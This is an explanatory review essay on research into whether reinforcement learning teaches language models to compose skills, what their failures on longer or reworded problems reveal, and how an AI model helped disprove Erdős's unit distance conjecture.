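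The comparison with imitation is less decisive than it looks in the table, because the model had only its own successes to imitate. Zhao and colleagues' small models did learn to combine writing skills by imitating texts from GPT-4, so imitation can teach a model to combine skills when the examples are good enough.

The gains may have come partly from restoring an ability Llama already had, rather than from teaching it a new one. Llama had just learned from 116,000 examples that each stopped after one function, which may have taught it to stop there. Before it practised pairs, it ignored the combination in more than half of its answers to three-function problems, for example by working through only one function. After reinforcement learning on pairs, it no longer did this, and its most common mistake was to apply one of the functions wrongly.

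### Teaching the parts first

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (December 2025), Cheng, Yin and colleagues asked what a model has to know before reinforcement learning can help it combine skills. They invented thousands of biographies and wrote questions that need two skills, recalling a fact from training and reading a new one from the prompt. To answer one question, the model must give the occupation of the business partner of a company's new chief editor. The prompt names the editor, but the model has to recall who her partner is.

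One copy of each model learned the two skills from separate questions, and another learned from questions that combined them. Both learned by imitation with written steps. The researchers then gave both copies reinforcement learning on combined questions and tested them at three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the model had practised the same sequence of relations with other people. The middle level used new sequences of practised relations. At the hardest level, which Cheng and colleagues call zero-shot, at least one relation had never appeared in any practice question. These are the percentages for Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters:

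| Training | Practised sequence | New sequence | Unpractised relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate skills | 14.9 | 20.4 | 20.8 |
| Separate skills, then reinforcement learning | 74.9 | 58.8 | 36.9 |
| Combined questions | 51.3 | 41.0 | 10.5 |
| Combined questions, then reinforcement learning | 83.8 | 71.5 | 17.1 |

Cheng and colleagues emphasize the last column, where training on separate skills followed by reinforcement learning reached 36.9 per cent and imitation on combined questions reached 10.5. Part of that gap existed before reinforcement learning, when the model with separate skills already scored 20.8 per cent. The fairest comparison is between the two copies that received reinforcement learning, which scored 36.9 and 17.1 per cent.

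Teaching the skills separately gave a clear advantage only when a question used a relation that the model had never practised. On new sequences of practised relations (the middle column), Llama did better if it had started with combined questions, and a slightly larger Qwen model scored about 67 per cent with either start. The results in that column don't support the paper's title, which calls separate skills "the prerequisite".

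The two copies of the Qwen model also differed when given repeated attempts. Reinforcement learning gave the copy first trained on separate skills a lead that remained at 512 attempts. For the copy first trained on combined questions, the version before reinforcement learning caught up by 32 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect. So the same reward training could extend what a model could do or mainly make it more consistent, depending on its earlier training.

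Imitation also did fairly well when the Qwen model learned from a mix of separate and combined questions. It scored 43 per cent on unpractised relations, compared with 51 per cent when the model learned separate skills and then had reinforcement learning. Most of the second method's improvement over imitating combined questions alone came from a better mixture of examples.

### Practice on whole tasks

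Even if a model first learns skills separately, it may later need to practise combining them. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on pairs of mathematical skills, but no training problem required both. The models often scored above 69 per cent on the individual skills, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the training, which never rewarded combining the skills.

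Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, tested this more directly with 24 of Yuan and colleagues' string functions. They distinguish skills, such as reversing a string, from routing, which determines the earlier results that each step uses. A third step might take only the result of the first, or join the results of the first two. They first trained a model to imitate compound traces, which are worked solutions with three steps. Then they gave copies of it the same amount of reinforcement learning on different problems and tested them on new four-step combinations:

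- With imitation alone, the model got 4.8 per cent right.
- After reinforcement learning on single functions and routings, it got 14.8 per cent.
- After reinforcement learning on three-step problems, it got 42.6 per cent.

Kong and colleagues also removed eight functions from the reinforcement learning, and accuracy fell on combinations that used them. Adding the functions back individually barely improved accuracy on longer combinations, but adding back combinations that contained them restored most of what was lost. Something similar happened with routing. The model seems to need practice both at using a function and at passing its result to other functions.

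They also recommend compound traces for the imitation stage, which appears to contradict Cheng and colleagues. But they tested the model by combining functions it had practised, as in the middle column of the table above, where Llama also did better after starting with combined questions. The two groups mainly disagree about how widely their advice applies.

A combined task can be hard for several reasons, and *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* separates three of them:

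- Longer chains: the model repeats one skill many times, such as inserting numbers into a list.
- Switching between skills: it inserts some numbers and deletes others. Starting from 1, 2, 3, it might insert 4 before the 3, delete the 1 and then insert 5 after the 2, which leaves 2, 5, 4, 3.
- Non-local dependencies: the calculation splits into branches that later merge, so the model has to return to results from much earlier.

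The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on small problems, using either single operations or whole tasks, and then tested it on problems up to three times as large. Training on single operations helped slightly with longer chains and hardly at all with switching. On branching tasks, accuracy quickly fell to almost zero as the problems grew, although the model could carry out the individual operations almost perfectly. Training on whole tasks worked better in all three cases and still taught the single operations, but it too became much less effective on large branching problems.

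One reason they give is that an early mistake spoils every later step. Another is that the experimenter supplies the starting list for a single operation, while in a chain the model has to continue from a list it produced itself, and it may never have practised on lists like that.

Some evidence also comes from ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next. After reinforcement learning on joined pairs, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 69 per cent on chains of three problems, compared with 40 per cent after reinforcement learning on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the averages were 78 and 58 per cent. These are averages over eight attempts, so they can't show whether the models trained on the original problems would have solved the same chains with many more attempts.

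### When successes are too rare

In *Select and Improve*, reinforcement learning brought no improvement unless models had seen examples of two-part chains. This seems to conflict with Yuan and colleagues' success, as the paper notes. The practice problems may explain much of the difference. Yuan and colleagues' model practised on pairs, some of which it could already solve, while the models in *Select and Improve* practised on chains of three to five parts, where successes would have been rarer.

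If a model succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts, the pass@k formula gives a 56 per cent chance that a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance is less than 2 per cent, so nearly every group is useless for training.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) describes what looks like this problem in chains of four string functions. Direct reinforcement learning left accuracy below 3 per cent, even with twice the usual training. First training the model to imitate solutions to combined problems brought accuracy to about 40 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50.

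Kong and colleagues give a mathematical account of what happens once some attempts succeed. Let q be the share of attempts that contain a useful choice, such as passing on the right earlier result. Let Δ be how much higher the success rate is with that choice than without it. Then

share among successful attempts − q = q(1 − q)Δ / overall success rate

Suppose the model makes the choice in 2 per cent of attempts, succeeding 30 per cent of the time when it does and 5 per cent when it doesn't. The choice then appears in about 11 per cent of the successful attempts, so rewarding those attempts makes it more common. If q is zero, the right-hand side is also zero, and rewarding successful attempts can't make the choice more common.

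This supports the sceptics' description of each update, but many updates together can still produce something the original model would almost never have written. Suppose a problem has five steps and the model gets each right 10 per cent of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 100,000 attempts, so it has only a 1 per cent chance of solving it even once in 1,000 attempts. It solves two-step problems about once in 100 attempts, which is often enough to learn from them. If practice on these raises its success rate on each step to 90 per cent, it will solve the five-step problem 59 per cent of the time.

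### New combinations and new parts

The sceptics' account fits best when a model already solves the practice problems sometimes, especially if it has imitated solutions to the same kind of problem. Kong and colleagues found the weakest results on new combinations when the imitation stage had already covered every combination used in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) adds evidence from older tests of composition. In one of these tests, the model has to translate commands such as "jump twice and turn left" into sequences of actions. When the test required longer sequences than the training had, a Llama model scored 12 per cent after imitation alone and 18 per cent with reinforcement learning added. But reinforcement learning mainly improved the first answer, and across the benchmarks imitation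 alone did about as well when the models had several attempts.

Reinforcement learning does more to create new combinations of skills when the model already has the individual skills, succeeds at small combinations often enough to earn some rewards, and is trained on problems that require combining skills. The evidence comes mostly from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on invented tasks. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that skills in real problems are harder to separate.

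The two sides also mean different things by "new". Yue and colleagues count a solution as new if the original model could not have produced it within a realistic number of attempts. Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a reasoning strategy that lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before by combining abilities it already has. On their five-function problems, the trained model partly met both definitions, because its lead grew with the number of attempts.

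None of these experiments shows a model learning a new basic skill through reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues' model learned what func_16 does before reinforcement learning began, from solutions based on the function's definition. The researchers doubt that a model could discover such functions efficiently through random attempts, and they leave open whether reinforcement learning could teach both the basic skills and how to combine them. In the conference version of their paper, they recommend teaching a model the basic skills first and then using rewards to teach more advanced ones.

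Their model carried something over from strings to numbers that is harder to classify. It may have been a general habit of working through every part of a problem. It wasn't a new function, and it wasn't a particular combination of functions, since no string function helps with arithmetic. Whether reinforcement learning created the habit depends on whether Llama already had it before the researchers fine-tuned the model on single functions.

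## What do failures on new, longer or reworded problems show?

A model may get a long problem wrong because it has no general method for combining the steps, because it has a good method but makes one mistake in a long calculation, because it lacks a fact it needs, or because the question has no right answer. The best-known studies of model failures differ in how well they separate these causes, and few check whether people make the same mistakes.

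### Multiplication drawn as a graph

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three tasks with many steps that depend on earlier ones. The first was multiplication, and the second was Einstein's puzzle, where the solver uses clues to work out which owner, pet and so on belong to each house. In the third, the solver picks numbers from a list to get the highest possible sum without picking any two that are next to each other in the list.

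They drew each solution as a computation graph, in which points hold values and arrows run from each value to the steps that use it. For 7 × 49, the steps are:

- 7 × 9 = 63 and 7 × 4 = 28
- 63 supplies a final digit of 3 and a carried 6
- 28 + 6 = 34
- 34 followed by 3 makes 343

The graph's depth is the number of steps on its longest path, which is four here. The average parallelism is the number of values divided by the depth, and it is a rough measure of how much the solver has to keep track of at once.

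GPT-4 got 59 per cent of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and ChatGPT 55 per cent. On all three tasks, accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero as the problems grew. Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect at the sizes it had trained on but did much worse on larger ones. Training it on written-out steps didn't help with larger problems either. Wang and colleagues' small networks had generalized after very long training, but GPT-3 showed no sign of this after 60 passes through the data, a training run that cost $50,000.

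The models had learned some shortcuts. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get it right without doing the rest of the multiplication. Dziri and colleagues also found that the partial calculations behind a test problem had appeared in training much more often when the model got the problem right. Of the correct answers to four-digit by two-digit problems, 82 per cent came with at least one wrong step, so the written steps can't have produced them in the usual way. The researchers suggest that the models were matching fragments of familiar calculations instead of following a general procedure.

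The fragment count is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that follows a general procedure also has to learn the pieces in training, and would probably do best with those it had practised most. The failure on larger problems is stronger evidence, although it may result from training only on short problems, as with the letter-shifting model in the "mirage" study.

Many of the mistakes were compounding errors. If a model writes 7 × 9 = 73, Dziri and colleagues call this a local error. If it then carries the 7 and correctly adds 28 + 7 = 35, they call the 35 a propagation error, because the step is right but starts from a wrong value. Propagation errors were usually more common than local ones. The paper also gives a limit on how well any solver can do if it sometimes slips. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step, and c the largest chance of getting back to the right value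 after one. The chance s of being right after n steps then obeys

s(n) ≤ (1 − ε − c) × s(n − 1) + c

If a model makes an error on 1 per cent of steps and never recovers, it gets 37 per cent of 100-step calculations right and almost no 1,000-step ones. If it can recover, the share it gets right approaches c / (c + ε) as calculations get longer, where ε is the error rate per step and c is the chance of recovering at each step after an error. Dziri and colleagues assume that recovery is very rare, which puts this limit near zero.

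The formula applies equally to a person working with a pencil, who would deal with errors by checking the work. If checking gave a solver a 9 per cent chance of recovery per step, against the same 1 per cent chance of error, the limit would be 90 per cent. The 2023 models mostly wrote each step once and moved on, whereas newer reasoning models often check earlier steps. The formula still holds, but the assumption behind the pessimistic conclusion is now less safe.

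Newer models do much better on related puzzles. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports results on very hard sudoku, which, like Einstein's puzzle, involves filling a grid under constraints. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro each tried 200 puzzles and solved none. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54 per cent of 50 puzzles and GPT-6 Astra solved 68 per cent. Opus 5.5 reached the limit on output tokens in 14 of its 23 failures. Most of the partly filled grids that come up in such a puzzle must be new to the model, even if the individual deductions are familiar. Matching large stored fragments is therefore a poor explanation for these successes, though the models may still rely on small ones.

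### When one fragment can stand in for another

People who say a model is only pattern matching rarely say what would count as something else. Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, define pattern matching precisely enough to test. Two fragments of an input are functionally equivalent if swapping one for the other never changes the answer, whatever the rest of the input is. A learner can't check every context, so it has to rely on the ones it has seen.

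Suppose Ann's mother and Bob's boss are the same person, Carol, but no text mentions Carol by name. The training text contains three facts:

- Ann's mother was born in Leeds.
- Bob's boss was born in Leeds.
- Ann's mother drives a Fiat.

"Ann's mother" and "Bob's boss" gave the same result in the one context they share. A learner that treats them as interchangeable can infer that Bob's boss drives a Fiat, which no text stated. But one shared context is weak evidence, because many people come from Leeds. If the text also gave both the same birthday, the number of shared contexts, which Chang and colleagues call k, would rise from one to two. If it gave them different birthdays, the learner should stop treating them as interchangeable.

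The coverage of a training set is everything a learner can reach by such swaps. Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as generalization within that coverage. A learner could not find out what Bob's boss drives by swapping if the text had neither given Bob's boss and Ann's mother the same result in a shared context nor linked them through a third description.

To test this, they trained GPT-2-style networks on random two-step tables with 50 possible values for each input, so that only swapping could help. One network trained on 10,000 of the roughly 61,000 eligible combinations. Training on 5,000 would already have put every test combination made of familiar parts inside the coverage at k = 1. Yet the network did much better on combinations with more supporting contexts, and its performance on those with few contexts improved slowly even after very long training. Outside the coverage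 it stayed at chance, but no learner could have done better, because the answers were random.

The data needed for perfect accuracy grew as a power of the number of possible values, at a rate that agreed with a mathematical proof in the paper. The rate stayed the same as the network grew from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, so in this setting a larger network didn't make up for missing combinations.

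The method fails when one variable affects the answer by two paths. Suppose the question is how much older Ann's mother is than Ann, or Bob's boss than Bob. Ann affects the answer twice, because it depends on who her mother is and on her own age. Suppose Carol is both Ann's mother and Bob's boss, and is 25 years older than Ann and 10 years older than Bob. Replacing Ann and "mother" with Bob and "boss" still leads to Carol, but changes the answer from 25 years to 10. The learner can safely swap only descriptions that start from the same person, such as "Ann's mother" and "Ann's landlady" if Carol is both.

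Chang and colleagues found that networks trained on such tasks formed separate representations of the same intermediate result. In the example, a network would represent Carol one way for questions about Ann and another way for questions about Bob, and would have to learn about her separately in each case. Chain-of-thought training reduced the data needed, but it didn't fully solve the problem unless the training data included nearly every combination.

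This is a real failure to compose, but the networks never saw the single steps on their own, as if no one had ever written down who Ann's mother is. Ordinary text usually names Carol somewhere, which makes it easier for both people and models to connect what they know about her. Chang and colleagues also describe two ways to generalize that fall outside their definition: using a property of the task, such as the fact that order doesn't matter in addition, and reusing the same operation at different steps.

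Even the models' pattern matching involves more than copying. When the two-step network succeeded, different fragments with the same intermediate result produced similar activations, and these were more similar when more contexts supported the match. The network had in effect formed its own representation of the intermediate result, which it had never been shown.

### Apple's puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which train to write long chains of thought before they answer. The researchers, at Apple, used four puzzles whose size they could adjust:

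- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding and jumping, in at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
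- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. On small puzzles, ordinary versions of the same models did about as well as the reasoning versions or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better on medium puzzles. Beyond a certain puzzle size, both scored close to zero. As puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although most were still well below their output limit.

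In the most surprising test, the prompt included the solution algorithm, so the model only had to carry it out. The models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size, on both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. So the main problem can't have been finding a plan or recalling one.

Compounding error explains only part of the collapse. Claude solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, nearly every time. If we take that to mean 95 per cent and assume the same risk of error on every move, it should have solved the eight-disk version, which takes 255 moves, about 66 per cent of the time. It almost never did, and its first mistake typically came around move 40. The risk per move must have grown with the number of disks, perhaps because their positions became harder to track.

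Familiarity with a puzzle seems to matter too. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, but in River Crossing it went wrong after about four. It failed even the version with three pairs of people, which takes 11 moves to solve. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web has few examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs.

The most widely shared reply was *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Lawsen, who credited the Claude Opus model with most of the writing, argued that Apple had ignored the models' output limits (9to5Mac, 2025), that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that a long solution doesn't make a puzzle hard. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, dismisses the reply as error-ridden and written as a joke. He may be right, but the objections can be checked regardless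 of who wrote them.

The objection about output limits is right for the largest puzzles. If a move takes about ten tokens, a 13-disk solution needs around 82,000, and the models could write at most 64,000. Apple has since removed puzzles with more than 12 disks. But an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,600 tokens, so the limit doesn't explain why models failed there. The instruction to write the complete list of moves every time the model considered a solution did make the puzzles harder. At 12 disks, the model wouldn't have had room to write the list twice.

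Some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible, because the boat held three people and six or more pairs need one that holds four. Apple has dropped these cases too, and points out that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a Spanish replication, also left out the impossible cases. According to The Decoder, models then reliably solved even large puzzles but still struggled with some of moderate difficulty, which makes size a less likely explanation for the failures on this puzzle. The replication also confirmed that accuracy drops sharply as puzzles become more complex, but attributed much of this to the design of the tasks and prompts.

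Others suspected that the failures came from randomness in how models choose each token, since one unlucky choice can ruin a long list of moves. Shojaee and colleagues removed this randomness by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token. The model then solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18 per cent with some randomness.

Apple also didn't let the models write and run a program, which would have made the Tower of Hanoi trivial. That was reasonable for a test of whether a model can follow steps itself, but the result is weak evidence of how useful the model is. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory got similar results, told Quanta Magazine that a system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls doing so reasoning.

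Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta in 2026 that the Apple results were wrong. He blamed a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Quanta reports no scores to back this up, and Bubeck said it would be interesting to revisit the results. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) uses nine puzzles and also describes a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. However, the models it lists, such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, came before GPT-5.5.

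Independent tests on a different planning puzzle partly support Bubeck. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* also covers difficult mazes, where the April models solved none of 200. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each solved 13 of 50, a large improvement in six months, though they still failed on most of the mazes. These results fit the view of Subbarao Kambhampati, who told Quanta that Apple had found how far a model's training lets it follow steps, and that newer models seem to have raised this limit, though unevenly.

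Rerunning Apple's puzzles on GPT-5.5 or later would test the claim directly. The test could use a design from *LEAD* (2026), which gives models the optimal strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping. In one version the model writes out the whole solution, and in another it receives only the current position and makes one move. If a model makes every single move correctly but fails at the whole sequence, it can apply the rule but loses track of its position in the sequence, while failure even at single moves points to a more basic problem.

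It isn't obvious that people would do better. Marcus says that people who master the Tower of Hanoi develop more robust solutions, and many could explain the method for any number of disks. But Apple's study reports no human scores, and writing out 255 moves without a slip tests patience as well as reasoning. Marcus also cites a Tufts University study in which the best robot-control model solved the puzzle in 34 per cent of three-block attempts and no four-block attempts, while a hybrid with a conventional planning program succeeded in 95 and 78 per cent. This is good evidence for adding a planner to a robot, but we can't infer much from it about a language model that only has to write the moves down.

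### Defining a concept and using it

Length can't explain every failure. GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, but then completed an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it didn't. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call this kind of failure a potemkin, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

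Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams written for people are invalid as tests of models if models can misunderstand concepts in ways that no person would. A teacher can test whether a student understands haikus with a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. The researchers call a minimal set of questions that catches every human misunderstanding a keystone set. A model with a non-human misunderstanding could answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong.

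"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. They then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly by judging whether something was an example, producing an example that met certain conditions, and editing one so that it did or didn't qualify. The overall potemkin rates, which measure failure on these tasks, were 0.55 for judging examples and 0.40 for each of the other two.

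The first figure, 0.55, is twice the actual error rate. Guessing on a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the rate to give guessing a score of 1. The models therefore judged about 27 per cent of the examples wrongly. The other two figures are ordinary error rates, but they may include failures unrelated to the concept. For example, a model asked for a game with a certain number of players, only some of whom have a dominant strategy, can fail because of the extra conditions. Rhyme and metre are also hard for a model that reads tokens instead of sounds.

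Mancoridis and colleagues didn't measure whether people also define concepts they can't use. They assumed that anyone who passes the keystone questions can apply the concept, and took a correct definition as the usual sign of this. But many students can recite the definition of iambic pentameter and then write a line that doesn't scan. The researchers anticipated part of this objection and ran a further analysis in which a model counted as having understood a concept only if it also classified some examples correctly.

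"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" argues that the underlying problem is incoherence, meaning that a model's uses of a concept conflict with one another. The poem is an example, since GPT-4o's later judgement contradicted what it had written. An automated procedure also found high rates of potemkins, and it gives only a lower bound on the true rate. But producing a rhyme that fits a poem is harder than noticing that two words don't rhyme, and GPT-4o had to produce it without written planning. People also make bad rhymes and notice afterwards. Lack of planning can't be the whole explanation, though, because DeepSeek-R1, the one reasoning model in the group, failed on 52 per cent of the editing questions, as badly as any of the others.

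These failures look more like a failure to combine knowledge than a failure to recall it, since the model had just stated the rule it needed. All seven models date from early 2025 or before, so it is uncertain how far the failures persist in newer models.

### Information that the answers don't reflect

A model might also represent a combination correctly without using it. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, looked for this in two-word phrases, where which inferences hold depends on the words combined: a new record is a record, but an alleged thief may not be a thief; a red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant isn't a small animal; and a trenchcoat is a coat, but a turncoat isn't a kind of coat.

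Dhar and colleagues put questions of these three kinds to 12 models with between 2 and 14 billion parameters. They also trained simple classifiers to read the answers to the first two kinds from the models' activations. The classifiers always did better than chance, whatever the model's size or type, but the models' own answers varied widely. On the first set of questions, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 scored 78 out of 100, and the version trained to follow instructions scored 18. They conclude that models reliably form compositional representations but don't consistently turn them into correct answers.

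The scores suggest that much of this happened because some models gave the same answer to every question. Three models scored exactly 78.49 on the first set, and five scored exactly 33.33 on the second. By the measure used, a model that always gives the same answer scores 33.33 if half of the right answers are "yes". It would score 78.49 if its answer were right for about 85 per cent of the questions. Those models were probably not judging the phrases, and the low score after instruction training may mean that the model had switched to favouring the other answer. These results look more like a flaw in the test, or a failure to follow the format, than a failure to combine an adjective with a noun.

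The classifiers' success is also limited evidence of composition. The model may not use the information they find in its activations, just as some bridge entities are readable but have no effect on the answer. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest changing the activations to test whether the information affects the answer.

### People on the same task

In *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026) gave people and models nearly the same questions. Each prompt described six people, listed who was whose friend, enemy, parent or child, and ended with a question like "Who is Amber's parent's friend?" The answer to some questions was the person, and the answer to others was a formula, such as friend(parent(amber)). In half of the questions, arbitrary letters stood for the names and relations.

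The 32 people answered only questions with two relations and got 77 per cent right, while the five models averaged 93 per cent on questions of that length. The researchers had already excluded eight others who got at least one of four simpler, single-relation questions wrong.

People did better at naming the person (83 per cent right) than at writing the formula (71 per cent). The models did the reverse, scoring 80 per cent on naming the person and 95 per cent on the formula, averaged over all lengths. Evelo and colleagues take this as support for the idea that models lack a connection between words and the world, but there are simpler explanations. Writing the formula in English only means rearranging the words of the question, which suits a language model. The people had to type the formula in an unfamiliar notation, but chose the person from a menu of six names, where a blind guess would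 be right about 17 per cent of the time.

The models' accuracy fell as the chains got longer, and compounding error explains nearly all of the fall. If a model gets two relations right 93 per cent of the time, it gets each one right about 96.4 per cent of the time, and multiplying gives the last column of this table:

| Relations in the question | Models' average accuracy | Expected if errors only compound |
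|---|---|---|
| Two | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Three | 88.2% | 89.7% |
| Four | 86.0% | 86.5% |
| Five | 82.4% | 83.4% |

The averages mix five models and several kinds of question, so the close match may be partly luck. Llama 3.3, the weakest model, fell to 69 per cent on five relations, below the 73 per cent expected. Still, none of these results resembles the collapse on Apple's puzzles. The models seem to have applied the same step repeatedly, with a small risk of error each time.

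Replacing the names and relations with letters lowered the models' accuracy from 95 to 80 per cent, although the structure of the questions hadn't changed. A general method for following relations shouldn't depend on whether the person is called Amber or h. But the people in Evelo and colleagues' study also did worse with letters, and that doesn't show that they can't work out who Amber's parent's friend is. Developers still treat this kind of sensitivity as a problem in current models. *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026) describes a test that Google DeepMind launched in November 2026 to check whether models answer simple questions consistently when someone repeats them or changes them slightly.

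## Can recombining known ideas produce new mathematics?

An open problem in mathematics is a good test of composition, because a model can't have memorized an answer that nobody had found, and experts can check the proof. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. The proof applies tools from number theory, most of them decades old, to a question about points on a flat surface.

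### Points one unit apart

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points on a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* gives the example of nine dots, which form 8 pairs one inch apart when placed in a row with one-inch gaps and 12 when placed in a three-by-three grid with the same spacing.

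Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* explains that smaller gaps work better in a large grid. If the gaps are a fifth of a unit, a point has partners one unit away that are 5 steps along a row or column. It also has partners 3 steps along one axis and 4 along the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². That makes 12 partners instead of 4. With gaps of 1/√65 there are 16, since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Numbers larger than 65 can give even more partners, but those partners are more steps away, so the grid needs more points to contain them.

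Erdős showed that a grid of n points with the best spacing has about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. He conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. OpenAI's model disproved this by showing that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero.

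Sawin (2026) then showed in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* that δ can be 0.014. At that rate, each doubling of the number of points raises the number of pairs per point by about 1 per cent, however large n becomes. The exact rate is still unknown, and the best upper limit on the number of pairs, from 1984, is about n^(4/3).

### The ideas that the proof joined

Number theorists can treat Erdős's grid as the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Some primes split into smaller factors in this system. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), and squaring 2 + i gives 3 + 4i, the diagonal step described above. Each additional such prime doubles the number of steps of the same length, from 8 for 5 to 16 for 5 × 13 and 32 for 5 × 13 × 17.

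The model's proof replaces the Gaussian integers with richer number systems called algebraic number fields, whose whole numbers form a grid in many dimensions. The proof then projects a block of this grid onto the plane. If many steps in the grid have length 1 after projection, many pairs of the projected points are one unit apart.

Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, a companion paper by nine mathematicians, trace the main ingredients to earlier work:

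- A counting argument, similar to one by Ellenberg and Venkatesh, finds the steps. In richer number systems, a product of prime factors may not correspond to an actual number. But the possible products fall into a limited number of classes, and if 1,000 products fall into 10 classes, some class must contain at least 100. Dividing products in the same class by one another gives actual numbers.
- A theorem by Golod and Shafarevich supplies an infinite "tower" of number fields with more and more dimensions, in which the number of classes doesn't grow too fast.
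- A method that Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had used makes chosen small primes split in every field of the tower, so that there are enough products to start with.

Mathematicians had already used such towers to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres. The new step was to let the number of dimensions grow without limit while keeping the size of the block fixed. If each increase in dimension multiplies the number of points by 100 and the number of pairs by 110, then after f increases there are 100^f points and 110^f pairs. For any f, the number of pairs is then the number of points raised to the power of about 1.02. This exponent stays the same as the number of points grows, whereas in Erdős's grid it falls toward 1.

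### Why specialists had not tried it

Most experts tried to prove the conjecture because they believed it, partly because it holds for most other ways of measuring distance on a plane. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal (the highest honour in mathematics), writes in the companion paper that he had thought a little about the problem but never about disproving it. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, adds that to disprove it, a mathematician would also have needed faith in number fields and a good knowledge of the theory behind the towers. Few people who work on points in the plane have that knowledge.

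Will Sawin gives a more technical reason. The natural way to extend Erdős's grid is to choose one number field and take larger and larger blocks of it. Whichever field you choose, this gives the same bound Erdős found, so the calculation gives no reason to try a sequence of fields.

Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using fields with a limited number of dimensions. He had thought of letting the dimensions grow, but such constructions take a lot of time and often fail. He suggests AI systems may have an advantage because they can keep at unpromising work for longer without getting overwhelmed.

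Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts who studied the proof would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent the same amount of time looking for one. This is plausible, but Wood formed that view after seeing the answer, and Tsimerman warns that a finished proof always looks more obvious than it was.

### What the model did and what people did

People chose the problem, which came from a collection of Erdős's problems that OpenAI was using to test its models. Lijie Chen, a researcher there, used the model that solved it. According to the companion paper, the model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then improved the presentation with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Two of Chen's colleagues checked the proof before outside mathematicians did.

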